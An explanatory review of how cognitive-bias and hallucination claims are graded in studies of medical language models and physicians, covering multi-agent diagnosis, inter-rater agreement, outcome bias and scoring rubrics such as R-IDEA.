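Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) published *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2024. For this version, they added two more combinations of agents and a comparison with three doctors, and replaced the definition of hallucination.

| | Preprint | Journal version |
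|---|---|---|
| Combinations of agents | One | Three |
| Runs | 80 | 240 |
| Definition of hallucination | Inappropriate discussion of cognitive biases | False medical information, or a response that does not address the question |
| Reviewers for hallucination | Not stated | Two doctors, working independently |
| Hallucinations reported | "None" in all 16 cases | No count in the main text |
| Right diagnosis in the final two, with the same four roles | 64 of 80 | 61 of 80 |

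Using two independent reviewers is an improvement, although the article gives no figure for their agreement. The new definition fits bias claims less well than the old one. A claim such as "The resident anchored on the D-dimer" contains no false statement about medicine and answers the question in the Senior Doctor's prompt, so a reviewer who followed the definition literally could pass it even if nothing in the discussion supported it.

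The journal version no longer has the column of "None" entries. Ke and colleagues list three appendices: case summaries with examples of the biases present, the agents' prompts, and the number of correct answers for each case. Their descriptions of the appendices do not mention a hallucination count. The limitations paragraph in both versions covers the reliance on published cases, the lack of images and possible biases in the model itself, but not the difficulty of grading bias claims.

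### What a count of zero can show

The researchers chose only cases in which someone had already attributed the misdiagnosis to a cognitive bias. They also told one agent to name biases and another to list lessons about them, so the agents could not follow their prompts without claiming a bias. The graders judged only whether the labels were acceptable and never faced a case in which the right answer was "no bias".

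This standard is easy to meet, because the common labels fit almost any wrong first diagnosis. In the chest pain case, one could say that Junior Resident I anchored on the D-dimer, closed the case prematurely by trusting the X-ray report, showed confirmation bias by counting the pain as further evidence of a clot, and showed availability bias because embolism is a diagnosis emergency doctors learn to fear. If the first diagnosis had been pneumothorax and the woman really had an embolism, all four labels would still fit, except that the D-dimer would be the evidence Junior Resident I had ignored.

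It is also unclear whose thinking the claims describe. In case 7, physicians during the pandemic mistook a pneumonia caused by *Legionella* bacteria for COVID-19, and the title of the case report attributes the error to availability bias. That is plausible for people who were treating COVID-19 every day, but Junior Resident I had no recent patients to remember. The closest equivalent would be the amount of text about COVID-19 in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, and the study didn't measure its effect. If the Senior Doctor accused Junior Resident I of availability bias, a grader could find the same label in the case report and accept the accusation, even though the report was about the human physicians.

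A claim of anchoring has a different problem, because the evidence for it is usually how the doctor handled later information. In case 2, physicians treated a 23-month-old girl for asthma through several emergency visits when she had heart failure. Those repeat visits are the best evidence of anchoring, but the researchers had removed everything that followed the first diagnosis. An agent that claimed the girl's physicians had anchored would agree with the case report, but nothing in the text it received would support the claim, so the claim would be a hallucinated justification even if it were true.

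An agent might know more than that text if GPT-4 Turbo had seen the case reports in training. The preprint gives two end dates for the model's training data, September 2021 and 2022, and argues that recall is less of a worry because more than half of the reports appeared later. The journal version drops this argument and gives the end date as April 2023, before which at least 11 of the 15 published reports had appeared. Some of them name the bias in their titles, including one subtitled "a case of anchoring bias", so a model that had memorized the report could repeat the bias along with the diagnosis. The agents solved the unpublished sixteenth case in all five runs, which is some evidence that they didn't depend on recall, but it is only one case.

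Even a perfect test of this size would leave room for a fair number of false claims. Suppose that inappropriate bias claims occur in a proportion $p$ of runs. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 80 runs, the bound is about 3.7%. If the true rate were higher, a count of zero would occur less than 5% of the time.

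But 80 probably overstates the number of independent tests, because it counts five discussions of each case and Junior Resident I gave nearly the same first diagnosis each time. The preprint reports a kappa of 0.988 for the consistency of these first diagnoses, which measures agreement between runs, not between graders. The results table also has only one hallucination entry per case. Counting each of the 16 cases once raises the bound to about 17%.

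Both figures assume that the graders would notice every inappropriate claim. If they noticed only some, the bound has to be divided by the share they noticed:

| Share of inappropriate claims that graders notice | Upper bound, 80 runs | Upper bound, 16 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7% | 17% |
| Half | 7.4% | 34% |
| One in five | 18% | 85% |

Ke and colleagues give no information about this share, so the zero doesn't rule out a high rate of unfounded claims.

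A few additions to the study would have made the zero much more informative. The most important is a set of cases without a bias, including some where the first diagnosis was right and some where it was wrong but reasonable. The first visit of the young man with appendicitis could serve as an example of the second kind. If the Senior Doctor still found anchoring in his case, the graders would have a false claim to reject.

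The researchers could also have planted false claims to see whether the graders caught them. An easy way to do this is to swap the bias discussions of two cases and remove the medical details. If graders accept the discussion of the woman's chest pain when it is attached to the girl's asthma, we can learn very little about either case from their approval. Some graders could also have judged the claims without knowing the correct diagnosis, because a first diagnosis looks more careless once graders know it was wrong.

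### Whether the discussion helped

Bousquet and Beltramin (2025), in *Advantages and Inconveniences of a Multi-Agent Large Language Model System*, a letter to the journal, question whether the study needed several agents. They were surprised by how far the agents had outscored the doctors, and suggest comparing the agents with a single model. One option they mention is "tree of thought" prompting, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and revises its first choice. They also worry about the cost of long discussions and that doctors would ignore so much text. They give the odds ratio between agents and doctors as 3.91, but the article gives 3.49. According to an editorial notice, the study's corresponding author declined to respond.

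Their request is reasonable because Junior Resident I was prompted to act as a hasty doctor, so its score of zero doesn't show what one model can do alone. The three human doctors read the same cases and put the right diagnosis first in 13 of 48 attempts (27%). GPT-4 Turbo might have matched the multi-agent group's score if it had been given a single prompt to provide two carefully considered diagnoses.

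In the journal version, the group with the Senior Doctor, who named biases, had the right diagnosis in 61 of 80 runs, compared with 55 for a group with a specialist in that role and 51 for a group with neither. Ke and colleagues tested each group only against the human doctors, who were right 23 times out of 48. The differences between the three groups would not be statistically significant even if all the runs were independent, so there is little evidence that naming biases improved the diagnoses.

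Later work includes the single-model comparison, though for other tasks. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested six multi-agent systems on six sets of medical questions, half of them with images. Discussion scored higher than the same model working alone in some combinations of model and question set, but it scored lower in many combinations where the single model was already strong.

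To find out what went wrong, the researchers drew up a list of ten failures from discussions by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, both much newer than GPT-4 Turbo. An automated judge then checked 14,400 cases for these failures. The table shows seven of the ten failures.

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
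| An agent shows no knowledge specific to its assigned specialty | 42.7% |
| The system accepts a view because of the role of the agent that gave it | 28.8% |
| The system contradicts its own earlier conclusion | 18.5% |
| An agent states a finding that is not in the case | 16.6% |
| The system overlooks contradictions between the agents' arguments | 5.5% |
| An incorrect majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

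The 98.4% figure is hard to use because a failure that occurs in nearly every discussion doesn't distinguish good discussions from bad ones. The individual examples are more informative. In one, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this invented finding and unanimously settled on a wrong answer. In another, three agents chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that summarised their views treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

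Zhu and colleagues use the term "authority bias" for the third failure in the table. This bias could also affect the set-up with the Senior Doctor. Junior Resident I may change its diagnosis because a senior colleague has accused it of anchoring, whether or not the accusation is sound. Ke and colleagues didn't test for this.

Authority bias is a claimed cognitive bias, but it is easier to check in a discussion between agents than in a physician's notes. The log contains everything the agents wrote, and the definition requires the system to rely on an agent's role instead of checking the case. The researchers also had three medical experts check the automated judge's verdicts on 400 examples, half of which it had flagged as failures. A majority of the experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged examples, or 24%, and found six failures among the 200 that the judge had passed. The rates in the table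 are therefore probably somewhat too high.

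## Why physicians disagree about which cognitive biases are present

Ke and colleagues had no answer key for the biases their agents named, and one would have been hard to get. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians which cognitive biases were present in a set of written cases, and the physicians agreed barely more often than chance. The physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, which, according to Amoretti and Lalumera, consistently treated cognitive bias as a central issue in patient safety.

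### Eight ambiguous cases with two endings

Each physician read eight accounts of how a colleague had worked up a patient, then chose the biases present from a list. Each case was written to fit two diagnoses about equally well, and none illustrated a particular bias. Half of the accounts ended with news that implied a correct diagnosis and half with news that implied an error. Each case had a version with each ending, and the two versions were otherwise identical. For the young man with appendicitis, this would mean giving every physician the same notes from the walk-in clinic, then telling some that he felt well the next day and others that surgeons had removed his appendix.

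The table also includes the share of physicians who thought the colleague had made a diagnostic error. That figure comes from Sherbino and Frank's *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, a write-up for a podcast that one of the study's authors co-hosts.

| | Ending implied a correct diagnosis | Ending implied an error |
|---|---|---|
| Biases named per case, on average | 1.75 | 3.45 |
| Physicians who saw a diagnostic error | 8% | 60% |

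Even when the ending of a case suggested that nothing had gone wrong, the physicians named almost two biases per case. Few of them saw an error in those cases, so in their own view most of these biases had not led to a wrong diagnosis. A bias label is therefore weak evidence of a mistake for a grader. A model that named one or two biases in every case, regardless of its content, would give labels much like those of the physicians.

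Only the ending differed, so it accounts for the other 1.70 biases. Physicians would therefore not have named about half of the biases they found in apparent misdiagnoses if the patient had done well. They named individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the ending implied an error. For example, if physicians saw anchoring in 20% of cases with a good ending, they would see it in 35% to 45% of the same cases with a bad one. A grader who knows that the diagnosis was wrong will probably be more willing to accept a model's claim of anchoring on the same evidence.

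Kappa for the individual biases ran from 0.000 to 0.044. To see how little agreement this is, suppose that physicians name anchoring in 30% of cases. If one physician names it in a particular case, the chance that another does so too, at the highest kappa in the study, is

$$0.30 + 0.044 \times (1 - 0.30) \approx 0.33$$

With no agreement beyond chance, the figure would be 0.30. Knowing that one physician approved a bias claim therefore barely helps predict what another will think of it.

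The choice of cases may have lowered these kappas. If none of the cases contained a clear bias, kappa would be close to zero however skilled the physicians were. But skilled physicians would then have left most of the list blank, and these physicians named two or three biases per case. So they either couldn't agree on which biases were present or named biases that were absent.

Clearer cases might improve agreement, but the evidence isn't encouraging. Reilly and colleagues showed videos containing eight biases to residents (physicians in specialist training) who had taken a year-long course on cognitive bias. On average, the residents identified 2.56 of the eight.

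The study was also small, with 37 of 71 eligible physicians taking part. Zwaan and colleagues acknowledge that the cases may have lacked detail and that nobody has defined who counts as an expert on biases. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the study doesn't support so broad a conclusion as Sherbino and Frank's suggestion that if experts cannot agree on the biases in a case, the subject "is not truly teachable". It does show that a single physician's judgement can't serve as the answer key for a model's bias claims in cases like these, where a grader most needs help.

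### Overlapping definitions

The physicians chose biases from a list, but medical authors don't agree on what the entries mean. *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, a survey of physicians about their own errors, defines anchoring as clinging to a first thought without considering other possibilities. *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* defines premature closure in nearly the same way, as clinging to an early diagnosis without fully considering the important findings.

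The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) uses definitions of anchoring and premature closure that are easier to tell apart, because only anchoring requires that the physician failed to act on conflicting information. But its definition of premature closure makes that bias very easy to find, because it requires only a diagnosis based on incomplete information. Information at a first visit is nearly always incomplete, so the clinic physician's "probable gastroenteritis" could count as premature closure even though he planned for the possibility that he was wrong.

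Search satisficing means ending the search for a diagnosis once one plausible explanation turns up. The digital mental health paper treats it as a subtype of premature closure, so a grader using that definition should tick both labels. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* lists it separately and defines it as missing additional diagnoses after the first. A grader using that definition could tick search satisficing alone for a physician who correctly diagnosed a patient's appendicitis but missed a kidney stone.

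Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement comes from vocabulary by merging the overlapping labels into one category, such as "stopped too early", and recalculating kappa. Even if kappa improved, the effect of the ending would remain unexplained, since the list of labels was the same for both endings.

There is also a dispute over whether these mental habits are errors at all. Amoretti and Lalumera sort biases into three groups: those that are reliable in a suitable setting, those that are less accurate but useful when a physician must act quickly, and those that have neither advantage. In their example, a physician deciding whether to send a patient to a coronary care unit looks for a particular abnormality on the heart tracing, then for chest pain, then for five other signs of a heart attack. At each step the physician seeks to confirm the suspected diagnosis, which Amoretti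 and Lalumera count as a useful form of confirmation bias in a wide sense.

That definition of confirmation bias is probably too broad for grading. It would apply to nearly every physician who tests a suspicion, so it would not help explain a misdiagnosis. Graders also often don't say whether they count sensible behavior as a bias. Two of them could agree completely about what the physician in the example did but disagree about whether to call it a bias, because one of them thinks it was sensible.

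### Judging a thought process from a text

Even with better definitions, graders would still have to infer an unconscious process from what a physician wrote down. AHRQ's *Possible, probable, sure, wrong*, a commentary on a case of premature closure and anchoring, notes that physicians document their diagnostic reasoning poorly and that there is no consensus on what a correct diagnostic process looks like. Without that consensus, graders have no definite standard for identifying departures from it.

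Asking physicians which biases affected their own diagnoses doesn't settle the disagreement. Those in the Japanese survey most often blamed anchoring, premature closure and availability bias for their errors, but they were choosing from ten biases the researchers gave them, and they knew they had been wrong. Dhaliwal (2016) warns in *Premature closure*, an editorial on Zwaan's study, that labelling a mental shortcut before using it is difficult and prone to error, and may lead a physician to apply a harmful correction.

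Graders have more evidence of bias when they observe physicians directly than when they read a written case summary, which seldom records how long a physician held on to an idea. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, trainees reached the right diagnosis in 85.1% of sessions, and anchoring was associated with delay, which could give a grader evidence of anchoring even when the final diagnosis was right.

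### Knowledge of the outcome

Zwaan's finding about endings fits other research on how physicians judge each other. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners to rate the care in four written cases. For each case, physicians were randomly assigned to read that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. For three of the cases, the table shows how many physicians rated the care as adequate. The researchers assigned the quality labels.

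| Case and quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The bad outcome in the abdominal pain case was a perforated appendix. Learning of it turned a large majority in favour of the care into a small majority against it. It also made the perforation seem more foreseeable. Physicians who knew about it put its likelihood at 32.4% on average, compared with 14.9% among those who knew no outcome. Plaum and colleagues call the effect on ratings "outcome bias" and the effect on likelihoods "hindsight bias", whereas Zwaan and colleagues use "hindsight bias" for the effect on judgements of a colleague's reasoning.

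The group that wasn't told the outcome is a valuable addition, because the physicians in Zwaan's study always knew it. Comparing the groups shows that a good outcome can distort judgement too. In the chest pain case, three times as many physicians accepted the poor care when they knew the patient had done well as when they didn't know the outcome. A grader who sees only correct diagnoses may therefore miss bad reasoning, just as one who sees only misdiagnoses may find too much bias.

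The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, got similar ratings whatever the outcome. The effect may be smaller when care is plainly good. The physicians also rated a bad outcome as unlikely in that case even after learning that it had happened, so they may have treated it as bad luck. Years of experience made no difference in any of the cases. Plaum and colleagues asked about the quality of care rather than named biases, so their results support Zwaan's explanation for the doubling but not for the low kappas. In *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality*, Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) base that conclusion on a survey with three written cases.

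*Why do we love to hate ourselves* (2017), a published response to Dhaliwal's editorial, describes an assumption that may lie behind this effect, the "hypothesis of special cause". This is the belief that a wrong diagnosis must come from a different and worse kind of thinking than a right one. Zwaan's cases contradict this belief, since the same thinking came before both endings.

Hiding the outcome from graders could reduce hindsight bias, but this is difficult when the claim they are grading reveals the outcome, as "anchoring caused the misdiagnosis" does. Researchers could shorten the claim to "the physician anchored on gastroenteritis", then tell half of the graders that the case ended well and the other half that it ended badly. If graders accepted the claim more often when told of the bad outcome, the difference would measure how much hindsight increased acceptance.

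### Croskerry and Norman on the causes of error

Whether a grader should accept bias claims at all depends partly on how often biases cause diagnostic errors. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, has made the best-known case for naming biases and teaching physicians about them. He distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking, which recognises patterns, from slow, analytic thinking, which can check them. In his account, intuitive thinking goes wrong in predictable ways, so physicians who know the common biases can learn to notice them, slow down and check. According to the emergency medicine blog article *Diagnostic errors* (EMOttawa, 2021), Croskerry has also called biases "cognitive dispositions to respond", which presents them as tendencies rather than personal failings.

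Croskerry's side can cite reviews of real errors. In 2005, Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 diagnostic errors and linked about 68% of them to a cognitive bias, most often premature closure. Amoretti and Lalumera add that such errors typically come from misapplying medical knowledge rather than lacking it. Experiments have also induced biases in physicians, particularly availability bias.

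Geoffrey Norman, an emeritus professor at McMaster University and a co-author of Zwaan's study, thinks missing knowledge explains more diagnostic errors than bias does. He and his co-workers object that reviewers of past errors tend to find biases because they know the diagnosis was wrong, as Zwaan demonstrated. They also consider the research thin. *Cognitive biases and heuristics in medical decision making*, a review of work up to 2013, covers 213 studies, 77% of which used hypothetical cases. Norman and his co-workers count only 15 of the 213, covering just seven biases, as studies of how bias affects diagnostic error.

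Other evidence comes from attempts to reduce diagnostic errors. If hasty thinking caused most errors, slowing down should help, but in several experiments physicians told to be careful and thorough were no more accurate than those told to work fast. In three studies, teaching trainees to recognise particular biases did not improve their diagnoses. Another study compared two checklists. The one with general questions about flawed thinking had no significant benefit, but the one listing 25 diagnoses to consider for the case at hand made physicians significantly more accurate.

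The checklist comparison is the best of this evidence because it tests the two remedies against each other, but it doesn't settle what causes the errors. A list of 25 diagnoses supplies knowledge, but it also makes it harder to stop at the first plausible answer, so it would help against premature closure too. Bias training could also have failed because biases are stubborn, as the usual account holds. Amoretti and Lalumera describe them as persisting even in people who are aware of them. Croskerry could therefore be right that biases cause many errors but too hopeful that training can correct them. Norman and his co-workers accept that bias and lack of knowledge probably both contribute, and that existing studies can't separate their effects.

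The two positions lead to different ways of grading. On Croskerry's view, "the physician anchored on gastroenteritis" may state a real cause, and a grader should look for information the physician had but failed to use. On Norman's view, the sentence leaves out the important part, what the physician didn't know. A better explanation would be something like "the physician did not know that appendicitis can begin with pain around the navel".

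Norman's kind of explanation is usually easier to grade, whether or not he is right about causes. A grader can check in a textbook whether appendicitis begins that way, and the record may contain evidence of what the physician knew. In this case, the physician told the young man to come back if the pain moved. This suggests that the physician had appendicitis in mind, which counts against the claim that he lacked the relevant knowledge.

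### Bias labels for DeepSeek R1's mistakes

Researchers have applied the same vocabulary to the models themselves. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave 100 questions to DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The questions came from MedQA, a collection written in the style of medical licensing exams. The model answered 93 correctly, which the paper reports as 93% diagnostic accuracy, although some questions were about treatment, ethics or statistics.

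One of the paper's three authors, a practising medical professional, reviewed the model's reasoning, and the other two added an analysis of its cognitive errors. The paper reports no measure of agreement and lists the use of a single medical expert as a limitation. It classifies the seven wrong answers twice, once in a tally of error types and once in a discussion that uses the names of human biases.

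| Subject of the question | Error type in the tally | Bias named in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn with green vomit | Anchoring | Anchoring |
| Respiratory failure | Confusing cause and consequence | Anchoring |
| Blocked artery in a limb | Misapplied protocol | Omission bias |
| Porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that causes blistering in sunlight | Overinterpreted laboratory value | Confirmation bias |
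| Properties of an enzyme | Confusing two forms of the enzyme | None |
| Heart defect in a premature baby | Misapplied protocol | Possible commission bias |
| Flushing caused by niacin, a cholesterol drug | Overinvestigation | None |

Anchoring appears once in the tally but twice in the discussion. Of the seven errors, four were choices of treatment and one was about biochemistry, so anchoring on a diagnosis could easily explain only the other two.

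The newborn's case is the paper's main example of anchoring, but it doesn't fit, because anchoring means failing to adjust and the model did adjust in its written reasoning. The model supposedly fixed on a blockage present from birth and ignored evidence against it. But as Moëll and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper, its reasoning arrived at the correct cause, a malformed pancreas, and the model then gave the letter of a different option.

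The label of omission bias in the blocked-artery case is just as doubtful. Tufts Medicine defines omission bias as a tendency toward inaction, rooted in the principle of doing no harm. The model skipped the blood thinner that should have come before surgery, but it still chose to operate, so it hasn't shown a preference for doing nothing.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the model's reasoning on the flushing question. The medical reviewer writes that the model correctly identified niacin as the cause and ruled out rare tumours, but according to the later analysis, the model attributed the flushing to rare tumours. Disagreements about what a text contains should be much easier to settle than disagreements about bias, and a second reader checking the labels would probably have caught this one.

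Only the wrong answers received bias labels. Moëll and colleagues judged the reasoning behind the correct answers to be sound. They may be right, but the physicians in Zwaan's study found fewer faults when they believed the diagnosis was correct. A fairer test would mix right and wrong answers without telling reviewers which were which.

The reasoning behind wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for correct ones. Moëll and colleagues suggest that the extra length may reflect uncertainty or attempts to rationalise a wrong conclusion. Harder questions would produce the same pattern without any rationalising.

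Moëll and colleagues warn that there is "a speculative nature" to assigning human error mechanisms to a language model. They explain that the labels depend on their reading of the text and serve to help people understand the errors. Their abstract leaves out this caution. It lists anchoring, trouble with conflicting data, too few alternatives and overthinking as recurring errors, which closely follows the reviewer's comments on just one case, the newborn's. A later paper also omits the caution, citing the study as finding that anchoring and trouble with conflicting data were R1's most frequent errors.

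### Information-seeking failures in blood cancer cases

The later paper, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, July 2026), is a much larger study that tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. The models had to request information one item at a time over three rounds, from a first appointment to detailed genetic tests, and give a diagnosis and treatment plan in each round. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds, but only 25.7% in the last.

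Seventeen of the models showed their full reasoning, which gave 1,008 written traces to grade. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for five cognitive biases and three other errors in each trace. To guard against hindsight, they were told to judge an error by what the model knew at the time, not by the complete case. The agents found errors in 89 traces (8.8%), most often search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring.

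One author checked a random sample of 50 traces. If 8.8% of traces contain an error, such a sample would include only four or five of them, far too few to show whether the bias labels were right. Braitsch and colleagues report no agreement figure for those labels. Their kappa of 0.804 measures how well a panel of automated judges matched one blood specialist when scoring the models' diagnoses and treatment plans. Judges who agree that "acute myeloid leukaemia" is the right answer may still disagree about whether a model anchored.

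The categories also overlap here. In their methods, Braitsch and colleagues class search satisficing and premature closure as cognitive biases. In their results, they state that other errors outnumbered biases and that anchoring was the most frequent bias, although search satisficing and premature closure were more common than anchoring. The two statements are consistent only if they had moved both labels out of the bias category. Whether biases or other errors are more common therefore depends on how those two labels are classified.

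Braitsch and colleagues also looked for anchoring in the models' diagnoses across rounds. In 323 of 630 model-case pairs, the first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of these (65.6%) it was still not fully right in the last round. They call this "pronounced diagnostic anchoring" and say that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones. But correct diagnoses persisted in 151 of 307 pairs (49.2%), so the ratio is about 1.3.

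A diagnosis can stay wrong without anchoring. The last round required a much more specific answer than the first, and partly right answers counted as incorrect. In one case, models correctly began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and changed to acute myeloid leukaemia when the evidence changed, which is the opposite of anchoring. They still lost credit because they left out the full classification of the leukaemia, and 26 of the 29 initially correct diagnoses in this case counted as having deteriorated.

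Gaps in knowledge may matter here too, because a model that doesn't know which genetic test separates two subtypes of leukaemia has no reason to request it. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limit is information-seeking, not medical knowledge, and the fall in requests supports them. However, the requests look the same whether the model stopped early because it lacked the knowledge to continue or because it had settled on an answer. Norman's objection to bias as an explanation for physicians' errors therefore applies equally to models.

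### Hallucination and human bias

Hallucination and cognitive bias can both produce confident, mistaken reasoning, but they are very different to grade. A hallucinated finding adds something to the record, while a bias gives too much or too little weight to what is already there. If a model cites a temperature of 38.9 °C for the young man, a grader can establish that nobody took his temperature without knowing whether he had appendicitis, and learning the diagnosis shouldn't change that judgement. To decide whether the model gave too much weight to his vomiting, the grader needs a view on how much weight was right, and that view can easily change once the grader knows the diagnosis.

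Braitsch and colleagues list hallucinated information separately from other failures and found it to be rare. They compare the other failures to those of inexperienced physicians, who also stop searching too early. The comparison describes the behaviour fairly, but most of the causes they propose are specific to language models. By the last round, the record of a case could exceed 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and models retrieve information poorly from the middle of long texts. Models also do worse when instructions arrive over many turns than when they arrive at once. Neither problem calls for the remedy Croskerry recommends to physicians, and shortening the record might help a model more than a warning about anchoring.

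Two labels can also fit the same sentence. Suppose a model settles on appendicitis early and then invents a fever that supports it. One grader might record a hallucination and another might record confirmation bias. A grader can identify the hallucination from the patient's record alone, but identifying confirmation bias requires evidence that the early diagnosis led to the invention, such as repeated runs in which the fever appears when the model starts from appendicitis but not when it starts from gastroenteritis.

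## Scoring by physicians with rubrics

The physicians in Zwaan's study chose biases from a list and agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. A rubric gives graders more guidance. It splits a broad question, such as whether the reasons are good, into narrower ones, describes what earns each score, and explains how to combine the scores. Graders still have to use judgement, but on narrower questions, and a second grader can see which description the first one relied on.

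Suppose a model writes this about the young man with appendicitis: "Acute appendicitis. The pain has moved to the lower right abdomen, there is rebound tenderness, and his temperature of 38.9 °C points to an inflamed organ." The diagnosis and the first two reasons are right, but nobody took his temperature. Depending on the rubric, this answer can fail, or it can score 0.75 out of 1, 1 out of 1, or 4.4 out of 5.

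### Three forms of rubric

The simplest rubric is a yes-or-no rule. Wu and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the patient's record doesn't support or that is medically false. Their examples include invented numbers, so the answer about the young man would count as hallucinated. An automated judge applied the rule in their study, but a physician could use the same wording. On three tasks with hospital records, the judge found hallucinations in 7.7% of responses from GPT-4o and 27.5% of those from Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model.

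A rule like this is quick to apply, because the grader can stop at the first bad claim. The drawback is that one invented temperature counts as much as ten invented findings. Long answers also fail more often than short ones of the same quality. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims fails is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is about 10% for five claims and 45% for thirty.

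The wording also leaves room for disagreement. To pass, every relevant claim must be medically sound and must be either a quotation or a "faithful paraphrase" of the record. A strict grader could fail "the appendix is probably inflamed" because it is an inference, not a paraphrase.

A short graded scale allows partial credit. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, tested 19 models on simulated online consultations, from the first question to the follow-up. One of their 22 measures scores the reasons for each diagnosis on four criteria and takes the average:

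| Criterion | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the diagnosis | Mentions all key findings | Misses one or two | Misses several, or relies on evidence not in the case |
| Evidence against alternatives | Uses negative findings correctly | Uses some of them | Ignores them |
| Causes and timing | Medically sound | Minor inconsistencies | Medical errors |
| Uncertainty | Suitable confidence, with reasonable alternatives | Somewhat too confident or too doubtful | Badly misjudged |

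The answer about the young man fits two descriptions in the first row. If the key findings are the moving pain and the rebound tenderness, it mentions both and fits the description for a 1. But it also relies on a temperature that isn't in the case, which fits the description for a 0. Two careful physicians could easily choose differently, so with full marks on the other criteria, the answer's average could be 1.00 or 0.75. A rule for which description takes priority would fix this.

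The last row has a more serious problem. It gives "certain when wrong" as an example of badly misjudged confidence, so the grader has to know the correct diagnosis. A model that was confident of gastroenteritis after the young man's first visit would lose marks because the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, even if the findings that day justified its confidence.

The third form scores many aspects of an answer separately. Jiang and colleagues proposed such a rubric in September 2026, with seven domains, most of them split into smaller items. Graders score each item from 1 to 5. The weights in the table are optional and meant for diagnostic tasks.

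| Domain | What the grader asks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Are the claims true, and does the record support those about the patient? | 20% |
| Reasoning process | Does each step follow, and is a necessary step missing? | 25% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Are the summary, differential diagnosis, choice of tests and causal claims sound? | 30% |
| Temporal reasoning | Are the order and direction of events right? | 0% |
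| Uncertainty | Does the confidence fit the evidence, and does the model ask for what is missing? | 10% |
| Safety | Does the model recognise emergencies and avoid harmful advice? | 10% |
| Communication | Is the answer clear and suited to its reader? | 5% |

"Plausible but unsupported fabrications" earn a 2 for factual accuracy. If the answer about the young man gets 2 there and 5 everywhere else, its weighted score is

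$$0.20 \times 2 + 0.80 \times 5 = 4.4$$

The zero weight for temporal reasoning suits a case that describes a single moment, but it fits the young man's case poorly because the movement of his pain is one of the main clues.

The detail of this rubric is most useful for problems that the simpler forms ignore. Graders must judge a differential diagnosis by the evidence available at the time, so a model that ranked gastroenteritis first and appendicitis second after the first visit could still score well. They also record each error once and name the item it mainly affects. They lower a second score only if the error caused a separate problem on that item. Without this rule, the invented temperature could lower the scores for accuracy, validity and diagnostic reasoning, and look like three errors.

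The rubric has no item for claimed cognitive biases, but two of its items are related. For the first, graders score whether a model revises its differential diagnosis when new evidence arrives, and give a 1 if important evidence changes nothing. Failing to revise is the observable sign of anchoring, so graders can score it without deciding what the model was "thinking". The second covers causal claims, such as "The physician missed the appendicitis through anchoring". Graders may mark such a claim down as unsupported even if nobody asked the model to make it. If they can't tell whether it is supported, they can record "indeterminate" with a reason, which is better than guessing. The share of indeterminate grades would also show how often bias claims can't be checked.

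Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether physicians agree when they use the rubric. They note that trained examiners using an older teaching tool, the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, reached only fair-to-good agreement on its reasoning scores. Applying the whole rubric would also require a physician to give more than twenty scores per answer, which could tire physicians and give them many chances to disagree.

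### R-IDEA, a score for physicians' notes

R-IDEA, the best-known score of this kind, was designed to grade human physicians. Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Development of a clinical reasoning documentation assessment tool for resident and fellow admission notes* as a revision of IDEA, an earlier tool whose levels lacked clear descriptions. Graders score each physician's note on four things: a summary that interprets the patient's problem, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and an explanation of the alternatives. The total runs from 0 to 10, and 6 or more counts as high quality. When three graders scored the same notes, their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement.

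Two early studies used the score to grade language models on teaching cases that present a patient's findings in stages. *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) reported median scores of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for attending physicians and 8 for residents. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4.

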